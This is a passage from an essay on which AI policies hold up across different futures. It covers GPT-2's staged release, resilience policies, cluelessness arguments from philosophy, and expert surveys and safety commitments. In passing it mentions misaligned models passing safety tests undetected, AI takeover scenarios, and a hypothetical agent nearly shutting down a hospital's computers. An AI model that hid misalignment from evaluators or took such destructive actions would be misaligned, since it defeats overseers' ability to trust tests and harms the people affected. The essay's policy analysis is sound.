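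The essay is mostly about an action that failed because of how others responded. In 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI, the company released only part of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. People did eventually use language models for all three, but mostly much better models, and so far this has mattered less than Clark expected. Other researchers saw the partial release as a marketing trick or a breach of academic norms. Clark suspects that it led to more copies of the technology than a normal release would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. It couldn't have worked for long anyway, since by Clark's rough estimate the cost of training such a model fell from $50,000 in 2019 to $250 five years later.

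OpenAI also compared machine-written news articles with real ones, and Clark thinks this study helped ground the discussion in fact. Critics could dispute the findings, but publishing the experiment took nothing away from them, so they had little to oppose.

Clark concluded that it is better to promote "a couple of ideas you think are robustly good in all futures" than to bet on policies designed for a single future. The idea Clark kept came from the original GPT-2 announcement, which recommended that governments systematically track what AI can do and how it affects society. Clark called this "robustly good" because so many arguments about AI policy stem from different assumptions about how soon particular abilities will arrive.

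This claim is broader than the one from 2025 because it covers all futures, not just all dates, but the reason for it is still mainly about the pace of progress. It is convincing on pace, since Kokotajlo and Erdil would both learn something from better measurements, whichever of them is right. The claim is less secure if alignment is hard. Both camps in the Asterisk essay expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect, which makes it more dangerous for officials to trust a clean result. Clark admits that good facts don't guarantee a sensible discussion. Tracking AI's abilities is probably good in nearly all futures where officials understand what the tests can miss.

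### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that work under different worldviews. They expect the two camps to keep disagreeing, and they don't think officials can simply compromise between them, because a measure that contains a superintelligence may worsen the dangers of ordinary AI, and vice versa. They also reject weighing the outcomes by probability, because AI catastrophe has neither a useful record, like the one insurers use to price car accidents, nor an exact model, like the one poker players use to calculate odds.

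Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm, and sort the measures for doing so into four groups. They call three of the groups "no regret": protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press; building knowledge and capacity, for example through risk research, transparency rules and technical expertise in government; and more direct protection, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and legal cover for whistleblowers. The fourth group includes open model releases and more competition, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to reverse course. They are open about the limits of their claim, which makes it easier to trust than a promise about all possible futures.

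The AI Futures Project, replying from the other camp, also wants transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". Winter and Bullock's plan includes several of the same measures. But the AI Futures Project disputes the claim that limiting the number of developers makes society less resilient. It argues that a government trying to cut off money to terrorists would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also thinks the conflict between the two kinds of danger is exaggerated, since it would regulate the big companies first and most AI safety bills have tried to spare open-source projects.

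Whether a rule concentrates power depends largely on how it is written. A licence that only three companies can afford would concentrate power, while a treaty that slows those companies might make it less concentrated.

Some of the "no regret" measures are also less widely acceptable than they sound. Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect "equitable labor markets", and argue that this will help whatever happens with AI. Even if it does, people who agree about incident reporting can disagree about what a fair labour market requires, so the measure may not be robust to different politics.

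Resilience also depends on a government that can carry it out. Legislators have to fund it, and many agencies have to work together for years. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American federal government is not known for this. When they wrote in 2026, even transparency and auditing, which both camps want, had led to no concrete federal action.

### Several conditions at once

A proposal that looks safe on each point separately can be much less safe when we consider them together. Suppose its sign depends on five conditions, such as how hard alignment is and whether officials abuse their powers, and that each has a 90% chance of leaving the sign positive. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five do so is

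0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

If each of the five conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails. An advocate who checks only one condition can still honestly report 90% confidence. To be 90% confident about all five, we would need to be about 98% confident about each.

A greater chance of harm makes each unit of good more expensive, as with Muehlhauser's grants. If failure does as much harm as success does good, a project with a 59% chance of success is worth, on average, less than a quarter as much as one with a 90% chance.

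The 59% figure is an illustration that assumes the conditions are independent, which real conditions rarely are. A government that abuses its powers, for example, may also provoke stronger opposition. If all five conditions always failed together, the chance of success would stay at 90%, and if no two ever failed together, it would be 50%. A critic could also make any proposal look bad by inventing more conditions, since ten conditions at 90% each give only 35%. It's therefore fair to count a condition only if someone can explain how its failure would turn the action from good to harmful, because often a failure just makes the action less useful.

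### Stating the whole claim

Fist and colleagues come closer than most to testing several conditions. They chose policies that address serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and have some benefit even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. The policies also had to avoid disadvantaging careful companies and countries or creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. These criteria cover who leads and who acts, which Clark's test of dates left out. They don't directly cover what happens if alignment is very hard or how opponents will respond.

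The checklist below adds those questions and applies them to one of the 23 recommendations, that Congress should give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models.

| Question | Answer for CAISI's budget |
|---|---|
| What is the action, and how much of it? | At least $84 million a year, and authority to advise senior officials and AI companies directly, but no new power to block a release |
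| Compared with what? | CAISI's existing budget and role |
| Good for whom? | Mainly Americans; other countries gain if it shares its findings |
| Does it hold if AI arrives late? | Probably; the office would still help officials understand the AI they buy and regulate, at a cost of about $1.6 billion from 2027 to 2045 |
| If progress is very fast? | It helps less, because new models may appear faster than the staff can test them |
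| If alignment is hard? | Only if officials remember that a misaligned model can pass a test |
| If the main danger changes? | It helps against misuse and accidents, and does little about concentrated power |
| If someone else leads? | It helps less, because a foreign developer can refuse access |
| If bad officials run it? | It could do harm, though less than an office that can ban models |
| If opponents fight back? | They could cut the budget, but a testing office gives them less to resent than a licensing law |
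| Is it enough? | No |

The claim then becomes roughly that giving CAISI $84 million a year, instead of its present budget, would probably leave Americans better off whether powerful AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, and whether the main danger is misuse or accident. The claim is conditional on officials not mistaking a clean test for proof of safety, and on no administration using the office to punish companies it dislikes. Someone who wants a worldwide shutdown could accept this claim without changing their position.

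## Whether any action is robustly good for the long-run future

The claim about CAISI's budget covers only Americans until 2045. People sometimes make a far larger claim, that an action makes the world better when we count all its effects on everyone who will ever exist. Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for the worry that nobody can tell whether this is true of any action. If the worry is justified, we can't call any action robustly good in this sense, including work to make AI safer.

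### Effects that don't fade

Even a trivial action can have large effects on the distant future, as Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping an old woman across the road delays her and the helper by a few seconds, and they in turn delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which child it is. That child then makes a lifetime of different choices. These effects don't fully cancel out. If a million independent effects each have an equal chance of adding or subtracting one unit of value, the total ends up about 800 units from zero on average.

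Greaves nevertheless thinks we can go on helping people across roads. Doing so might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. The two possibilities cancel when we calculate expected value, even though the real effects won't. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the line between simple and harder cases doesn't hold, which would make the problem worse.)

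Complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when we have specific reasons to expect both large long-run benefits and large long-run harms, with no clear way to weigh them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares two charities. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, could save a young child's life for about $4,500, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. The nets seem obviously better, but their long-run effects are unclear. Saving children may increase the population, or may reduce it because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. A bigger population might produce more inventions or do more environmental damage, and either could slightly change the chance of human extinction.

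Mogensen's argument has three premises. First, long-run effects make up nearly all the difference in expected value between two actions, because the future could contain so many people. Second, the evidence about those effects is thin and mixed. Third, a reasonable person with such evidence need not settle on a single probability. Mogensen concludes that someone who wants only to do the most good may have no reason to prefer funding malaria nets to funding wishes for seriously ill children. The same doubt applies to work on AI risk, since nobody can observe how an attempt to improve the next million years turns out.

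Mogensen still believes the nets are better, and admits that the argument relies partly on an intuition about how uncertain we should be. The difficulty is finding a theory of rational choice that favours the nets without assuming we know more than we do.

### A range instead of a number

The third premise is easiest to understand with a small example. An action will either help the long-run future or harm it, and the gain and the loss are the same size, which we can call 1. If the chance that it helps is *p*, its expected value is

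*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

Someone whose best guess is 0.55 gets an expected value of +0.1 from acting, and so should act. But suppose the evidence allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.7 and gives no reason to choose one. The expected value then ranges from −0.2 to +0.4. Philosophers call such a belief an imprecise probability. Mogensen combines this with the maximality rule, which ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. Neither acting nor doing nothing passes that test, so the rule permits both.

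This differs from a tie, where a small bonus for one option would decide the matter. Here a bonus of 0.1 for acting only moves the range to −0.1 to +0.5, and the rule still doesn't favour acting. Two-thirds of the original range favours acting, but comparing shares of the range brings back the weighting problem of robust satisficing.

The maximality rule has the awkward consequence of letting someone turn down a guaranteed profit, as in an example Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both earns $5 whether or not it rains. But the rule lets someone who thinks the chance of rain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 refuse each bet in turn, because each loses money on average under some probability in that range.

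The rule's verdict also depends heavily on the most extreme admissible probability. If the lowest admissible figure is 0.51, everyone should act, but if it is 0.49, the rule gives no verdict. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones, so such a small difference shouldn't matter so much. Defenders can reply that we don't know whether to act if the answer depends on where we happen to draw the line.

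Another response is to keep single probabilities. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats these probabilities as fragile guesses, which new information could easily change. A person can put the chance at 0.55, act on it, and expect to revise it next year. Lewis argues that people make better decisions this way than with ranges, and that forecasters' record on hard geopolitical questions shows that such guesses can beat chance. That record supports guesses about elections and wars, but it is much weaker evidence for guesses about the year 10,000, because nobody will ever check those against the outcome.

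Greaves also doubts how deep the problem goes. Choosing a career, raising taxes for schools and even giving up caffeine involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows exactly how to weigh, and most people just use their judgement. This comparison with everyday decisions helps more with claims like the one about CAISI, which cover one country for two decades, than with claims about all of history, where, as Bostrom noted, nobody has comparable experience.

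### Whether reducing AI risk is an exception

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Its best-known defence is by Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, who think the case for reducing AI risk survives any reasonable amount of imprecision. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. That lowers the risk by

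0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. On their main estimate of how many people could live in the future, each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

To make bed nets look better, Greaves and MacAskill have to assume a much smaller future population, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and spending that averts only 0.001% of catastrophes. Then $100 of that spending saves about 0.001 lives. They think nobody should adopt a case this pessimistic as a single best guess. They also think, less confidently, that a reasonable range of probabilities wouldn't include it.

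Even their pessimistic case assumes that the spending does some good. But it might do harm, for example by making companies complacent or speeding up AI development. If $1 billion prevented one catastrophe in 100,000 but caused 1.2, each $100 would do as much net harm as killing 200 billion people. The enormous number of future lives magnifies both the harm and the benefit, so it can't show whether the spending is good.

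Greaves and MacAskill respond that it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. This is persuasive as a best guess. Under the maximality rule, though, a critic needs only one admissible probability on which the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, and doesn't have to show that backfiring is likely.

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that admissible probabilities do include such cases, mainly because of unawareness, which means that we picture some outcomes only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all. For example, "humans keep control of AI" covers both wonderful and terrible futures, and a planner can't examine each one. Past discoveries of crucial considerations, like those in Bostrom's nanotechnology example, also suggest that more remain to be found.

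Greaves and MacAskill accept that unawareness is real. Their example is someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future, knew nothing of what science would bring, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. They suggest adding a catch-all scenario to the analysis, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and estimating its value as we would for any other scenario. DiGiovanni thinks any such estimate is arbitrary. We also can't assume that undiscovered benefits and harms balance, because each new danger we find should change our view of what else we have missed, and nobody knows by how much. When a reader replied that this information should lead to a better estimate, DiGiovanni answered that it points in several directions and leaves the overall correction unclear.

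DiGiovanni is right that the size of the future can't justify an action if we don't know whether its overall effect is good or bad. DiGiovanni also thinks we are probably clueless about which of any two actions is better. This is harder to accept, because it would mean that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer preventing a nuclear war to starting one. Some philosophers treat a result like this as evidence that one of the premises is false. DiGiovanni responds that nobody can perceive an action's total consequences, so intuitions about them count for little. The argument is still being debated, and in June 2026 Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing* invited critiques of it on the Effective Altruism Forum, offering up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer.

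### Acting without knowing the total

One way to act despite cluelessness is to decide on the basis of the effects we can assess. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn this into a formal theory. They give an example in which saving a child with nets is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations gain 50 if natural resources last and lose 100 if resources run out. With a 30% chance of running out, the wish is worth

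1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6.

If buying nets could leave that chance anywhere from 30% to 80%, the total value of the nets ranges from 15 to −60, so we can't tell whether they are better than the alternative. Bracketing sets aside the effects on future generations. The remaining value is 10 for the nets and 1 for the alternative, so bracketing favors the nets.

The theory has a bottom-up and a top-down version. The first goes through the people affected one at a time and removes those for whom it is unclear which option is better. The second looks for the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up one can reject an option that would be better however the world turned out. Impartial Partially (2026) defends the bottom-up version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*.

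Both versions can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone with those preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up back where they started with less money. Kollin and colleagues describe a way to plan a series of choices that avoids this. Another problem is how to group the effects. DiGiovanni, who helped write the theory, has said the grouping can seem arbitrary.

A reader commenting on the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* pointed out that AI might soon kill many of the people the nets save, so even the effects on them may be unclear. Bracketing generally favours near-term causes, according to Kollin and colleagues, but it can't guarantee that near-term effects are easy to assess. Anyone who relies on bracketing also gives up the claim that the action is good when all its effects are counted.

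Building options and knowledge looks safer, and is similar to the strategic analysis and capacity building that Bostrom argues for. Greaves and MacAskill suggest researching which actions would help the far future, or keeping money in a fund until a good opportunity appears. One precedent for waiting is Benjamin Franklin's gift of £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, which by 1990 had grown to almost $5 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia.

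Greaves and MacAskill treat 2% as a cautious estimate of the annual chance that a fund set up to do good in the far future fails. At an assumed return of 5% a year, money grows about 130-fold in a century, but the fund has only a 13% chance of keeping its purpose that long. If a fund that loses its purpose does nothing, the average result is still 17 times the original sum. If it keeps growing and then does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, the average is well below zero. Waiting a century is also useless if the important decisions about AI come within ten years. Research has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the people who later use it want good things and choose well.

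DiGiovanni points out that people can also follow ordinary moral reasons, such as honesty and compassion, without calculating the total consequences. These reasons can be quite demanding. An AI company that knows its model failed a safety test shouldn't tell a regulator that it passed, whatever the long-run consequences. Honesty is much less useful for deciding whether the regulator should be able to ban the model.

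### When people value the future differently

Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether an action is good, most clearly when the action would prevent extinction. Someone who values the creation of happy lives will think extinction is a vast loss. On some other moral views, people who never exist lose nothing, so the main harm of extinction is to those alive when it happens. Someone who gives most weight to preventing suffering may even think a long future would be bad overall if it contained enough misery.

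The invented figures below show how the weights matter.

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Value with equal weights | Value if suffering counts 30 times as much |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans keep control of AI | 100 | 5 | +95 | −50 |
| AI takes control | 40 | 10 | +30 | −260 |

Replacing extinction with a future under human control gains 95 with equal weights but loses 50 with the heavier weight on suffering. The two people therefore disagree about work that only makes extinction less likely, but both favour work that prevents an AI takeover in which civilisation continues. Human control is better than such a takeover by 65 with equal weights and by 210 with the heavier weight on suffering.

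Greaves and MacAskill use this kind of reasoning to defend AI safety work. In many takeover scenarios the future has a large population either way, so the work affects how well those lives go. Making them go better is good on most moral views, even if the future is bad overall. But this depends on human control producing the better lives. If people carried cruel practices into space and the suffering in the middle row rose from 5 to 15, that row's value in the last column would fall to −350, and the person focused on suffering would prefer the takeover.

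### Candidates that survive both problems

No action is robustly good for the long-run future if we accept all of DiGiovanni's premises, because they also undermine the case for research and saving. A few candidates remain under a weaker standard that lets us trust a careful judgement that an action is more likely to help than to harm. One is work to stop an authoritarian leader from using AI to hold power permanently. People who want more happiness and people who want less suffering both have reason to fear that outcome, whether or not they believe the future will be good. The method still matters, because licences could concentrate power.

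Research on the effects of AI policies qualifies as robustly good, though people who disagree about values may use the same findings for opposite purposes. Promoting wisdom and cooperation partly avoids that problem, because it can help people with different aims find plans they all accept. It could still backfire, but one reader of DiGiovanni's summary considered the possible harms and doubted that they outweigh the benefits. Preventing extinction for its own sake qualifies only for people who expect the future to be good by their own standards.

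## Published lists of recommended AI safety practices

Officials often look to published lists of AI safety measures for evidence that an action will probably help. Researchers compile some of these lists by surveying specialists. Companies and governments negotiate others, and panels of experts write long reviews of what developers could do. Most of these lists fall well short of claiming that every item is robustly good, even when many experts have put their names to them.

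### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

After Muehlhauser reported in 2021 that specialists couldn't agree on intermediate goals, Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey about these goals from the think tank Rethink Priorities. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals. They also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage transformative AI well, and estimated when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe.

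In March 2023 the team announced the survey, which was about which goals might backfire, but did not publish the results. Readers had to request access to an online folder and follow a policy on sharing its contents. The report inside the folder explained the policy, and a later comment on the announcement by MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) suggests that the team was worried that wide circulation could cause harm. MichaelA approved every request, usually within a day. In July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because their sense of "the risks vs benefits" had changed and partly because the folder had apparently reached its limit on individual users.

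A second survey was public from the start. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked specialists about 50 statements of what "AGI labs" should do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The researchers took the statements from what labs already did or planned, published proposals and conversations with experts.

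The survey used a purposive sample of people chosen for their expertise and availability rather than at random. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied, about half of them from the labs and the rest mostly from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Ord were among the 33 who agreed to be named. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

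On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven statements won the support of 98%, or 50 of the 51 people. According to these, labs should:

- assess a powerful model's risks before releasing it
- test it for dangerous capabilities
- commission audits by outsiders
- hire external red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses
- restrict who can use the model and how
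- monitor its use after release
- check research for potential harms before publishing it

The least popular idea, that labs should notify one another before releasing a powerful model, averaged 0.4 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Not releasing models much more capable than any existing ones scored 0.6, and letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before release scored 0.7. Notifying the government and notifying the people a model would harm each scored 0.9. No statement drew more than 16.2% disagreement.

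Lab employees supported the list more strongly than anyone else, although their own employers would have to follow it. Their average score was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. They were less enthusiastic about two measures that could delay a product. They averaged 0.5 on notifying a government before release, compared with 1.5 for academics, and 1.4 on pausing development after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Neither difference was statistically significant, because each group had so few people.

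Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. The statements also don't specify when labs should act, so someone who wanted a practice in place immediately and someone who wanted it only as AGI approached could agree with the same statement.

### Newer surveys

More recent surveys ask narrower questions. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 took part. Participants rated each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. Importance was judged by whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. Tractability was judged by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score was its average importance multiplied by its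 average tractability.

Research into how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, with

5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25.

Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second with 20.22, and tests for deception and similar behaviour were close behind with 20.19. But only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have scored about 19.8 and come third. O'Brien and colleagues advise reading the results as directional.

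Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. They include securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and working out how models reason internally. A funder with $500 million might reasonably start with these areas, so the ranking is best read as advice for one budget size.

RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports on an early 2025 survey of 24 experts based in the United States. The survey used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers a series of questionnaires to see how far its members can agree. The panel considered 11 categories of legal and policy measures and was not optimistic about most of them. It considered incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on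 particular actors were among the least promising.

This result can be consistent with the 2023 survey, in which almost everyone wanted audits. The 2023 respondents said what labs should do, while the RAND panel judged whether particular laws and policies were desirable and feasible. A person can think that OpenAI should hire outside auditors and also expect Congress to write a bad audit law, or none. The survey's 98% support for audits is therefore poor evidence for making them compulsory.

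The largest of the new studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts from around the world, who judged how severe different risks are, who is vulnerable to them and who should be responsible for dealing with them. The researchers did not ask which measures would work. They found that much of the disagreement about responsibility was about values, so more data wouldn't settle, for example, whether the companies that supply computing infrastructure should answer for harm caused by many AI agents interacting.

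A smaller study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), comes closer to testing whether a measure appeals to people with different forecasts. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers. Those at the leading companies regularly discussed AI that improves itself, while the academics were systematically sceptical. The interviewees nevertheless generally preferred transparency to "red lines", fixed limits that AI developers must not cross. Like the joint essay in Asterisk, this is modest evidence that transparency is robust to disagreement about the speed of progress.

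### What companies and governments agreed

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025.

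The sixteen companies that signed the commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their models. They also promised red-teaming, better protection for unreleased models, and incentives for outsiders to find and report problems. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes the text as setting out three outcomes the companies are expected to achieve. A promise goes further than a recommendation, but signing was voluntary, so the list could contain only what all sixteen competitors were willing to accept. The list is therefore better evidence that the practices are not too burdensome for companies than that they work.

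The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has more force because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although signing is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites it as a framework that reflects the practice of assigning responsibility for managing risks to particular roles within a company.

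### What expert panels wrote

Governments requested the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical comments, but the independent writers had the final say. People with very different views on AI helped with its account of safety practices. Kapoor was one of the writers, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, as was Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that people could lose control of AI.

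The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so its contributors didn't have to agree on what governments should do. It lists practices alphabetically, describes how developers use them, and notes that some won't suit every developer. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

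The *International AI Safety Report* says that several imperfect safeguards can offer much stronger protection together than separately, but it does not tell governments to require any of them. Readers can understandably see the statement about combining safeguards as advice. IISD, an institute that reports on sustainable development policy, wrote that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk.

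The recommendations in the *Singapore Consensus* concern research. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the document came out of a 2025 conference of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. The organisers wanted to identify research areas that were "broadly agreed to be valuable", according to SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

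The newest edition is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues drew its proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other research agendas, then revised the draft over several rounds of comments from a steering committee and attendees of a May 2026 meeting. They call it a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". The contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

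The 2025 edition had grouped research under assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that trying to prevent harm was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that can act with little human oversight. One is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs. According to the companion report, the evidence for the ten principles is uneven, and practices are least settled in areas such as systems of many interacting agents.

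### The same names for different actions

Several practices appear on many lists. The table compares their wording, using the full statements from *New Survey*, a summary by Schuett and colleagues. The last column adds an example from another list where useful.

| Practice | Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | *Singapore Consensus*, 2026 | Another list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
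| Audits | "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" | Formal reviews, "carried out internally or by an external party" | "secure evaluation infrastructure for third-party scrutiny" | Romanosky and colleagues: "mandatory audits" |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | "run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities" | Tests for "particularly dangerous knowledge or skills" | "harder cyber capability evaluations" | O'Brien and colleagues: "Cyber-capability evaluations" |
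| Red-teaming | "commission external red teams before deploying powerful models" | People or automated systems "pretend to be an adversary" | "adversarial testing of multiple agents working together" | Seoul commitments: "internal and external red-teaming" |
| Thresholds | "pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" | Limits that "trigger specific risk management actions when exceeded" | "agreed risk thresholds" | Seoul commitments: thresholds left for a later summit in France |
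| Incident reporting | "report accidents and near misses to appropriate state actors and other AGI labs" | "systematically documenting and sharing cases" of harm | "shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents" | Seoul commitments: "work toward information sharing" |
| Transparency | "publish the results or summaries of internal risk assessments" | "publicly disclosing certain information", or sharing it with industry or government | "giving external authorities awareness of internal deployments" | Seoul commitments: published safety frameworks |
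| Staged release | "start with a small number of applications and fewer users" | "staged releases or API access" | "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials" | — |

Practices with similar names can require very different things. For example, if a company's own staff review a model's performance a year after release, that counts as an audit under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. It does not meet the 2023 statement's criteria, because the reviewers are insiders and customers already have the model. The RAND panel considered a still stronger practice, an audit required by law.

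Incident reporting varies in a similar way. If an engineer stops an AI agent just before it shuts down a hospital's computers, the 2023 statement would have the lab tell the government and rival labs. The *International AI Safety Report* defines incident reporting as covering cases where AI has caused harm, so this near miss might go unreported. The difference could matter, since aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses.

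The lists differ most on what should happen after a model crosses a threshold. The 2023 statement calls for the lab to stop development, while any prepared response would satisfy the *International AI Safety Report*, even if it were only extra monitoring. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for research that would help people agree on thresholds. Of the three, only the 2023 statement supports a mandatory pause.

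### Which lists claim robustness

None of these lists shows that its items are no-regret. The surveys report only what respondents supported, considered feasible or thought money could achieve, and the *International AI Safety Report* does not claim that its practices are safe choices in every future.

The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* comes closest to claiming robustness. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn is often an "area of mutual interest" that "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. Their examples for AI include risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods. One would use features built into hardware to let a company or government prove it was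 keeping a promise without revealing secrets.

This claim is about what is good for each party, so it addresses who leads in AI, a question many American proposals leave out. Chinese and American researchers both helped write it, which makes it more credible. It is also carefully qualified by the word "often" and an exception for sensitive intellectual property. But an action that is good for every party today can still be bad for all of them in some futures. For example, if China and the United States adopted the same test, a misaligned model that passed it would mislead both governments.

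## What expert agreement shows and does not show

In a 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues found "overwhelming" support among specialists for many practices, with 98% agreeing that AI companies should commission outside audits. They did not conclude that an audit law would be robustly good. That conclusion assumes that the respondents were a fair sample of the people whose judgement matters, that they formed their opinions separately, and that they read each statement in the same way. It also assumes that they considered whether the measure would do more good than harm once everyone had reacted to it.

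### Who answered, and what they could choose

Two reviewers assessed the survey for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, and both rated it highly. But one warned in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) that safety-minded people may have been over-represented. Schuett and colleagues had conceded much of this, writing that their list "was likely biased towards experts that were known to the author team". They also looked for people with a track record in AGI safety and governance, which someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy is unlikely to have.

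Of the 92 people invited to the survey, 41 didn't answer. Even if all 41 had opposed audits, 50 of the 92, or 54%, would still have been in favour. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger limitation than the missing answers, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include safety engineers and specialists from aviation and nuclear power.

The choice of statements is a separate problem. The second reviewer, who had what The Unjournal (2025) calls a minor conflict of interest, pointed out that some statements came from what the labs already did or planned to do. This may partly explain why lab employees were the most enthusiastic group. It doesn't make the practices bad, but a list based on current practice can easily leave out the measures companies would most dislike. None of the 50 statements proposed that labs stop trying to build AGI, so the survey couldn't measure support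 for that.

Respondents also suggested another 50 practices they thought were missing. Only two of these came from more than one person: an internal review board and a "merge and assist" clause, which is a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely and to help it instead. The suggestions were likely to vary somewhat because the most obvious ideas were already on the list. Still, experts seem to agree much more when rating other people's ideas than when suggesting their own.

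### How many opinions 51 experts amount to

Averaging many people's estimates works because their mistakes partly cancel out. If they tend to make the same mistakes, there is less to cancel. A standard formula gives the number of fully independent experts whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

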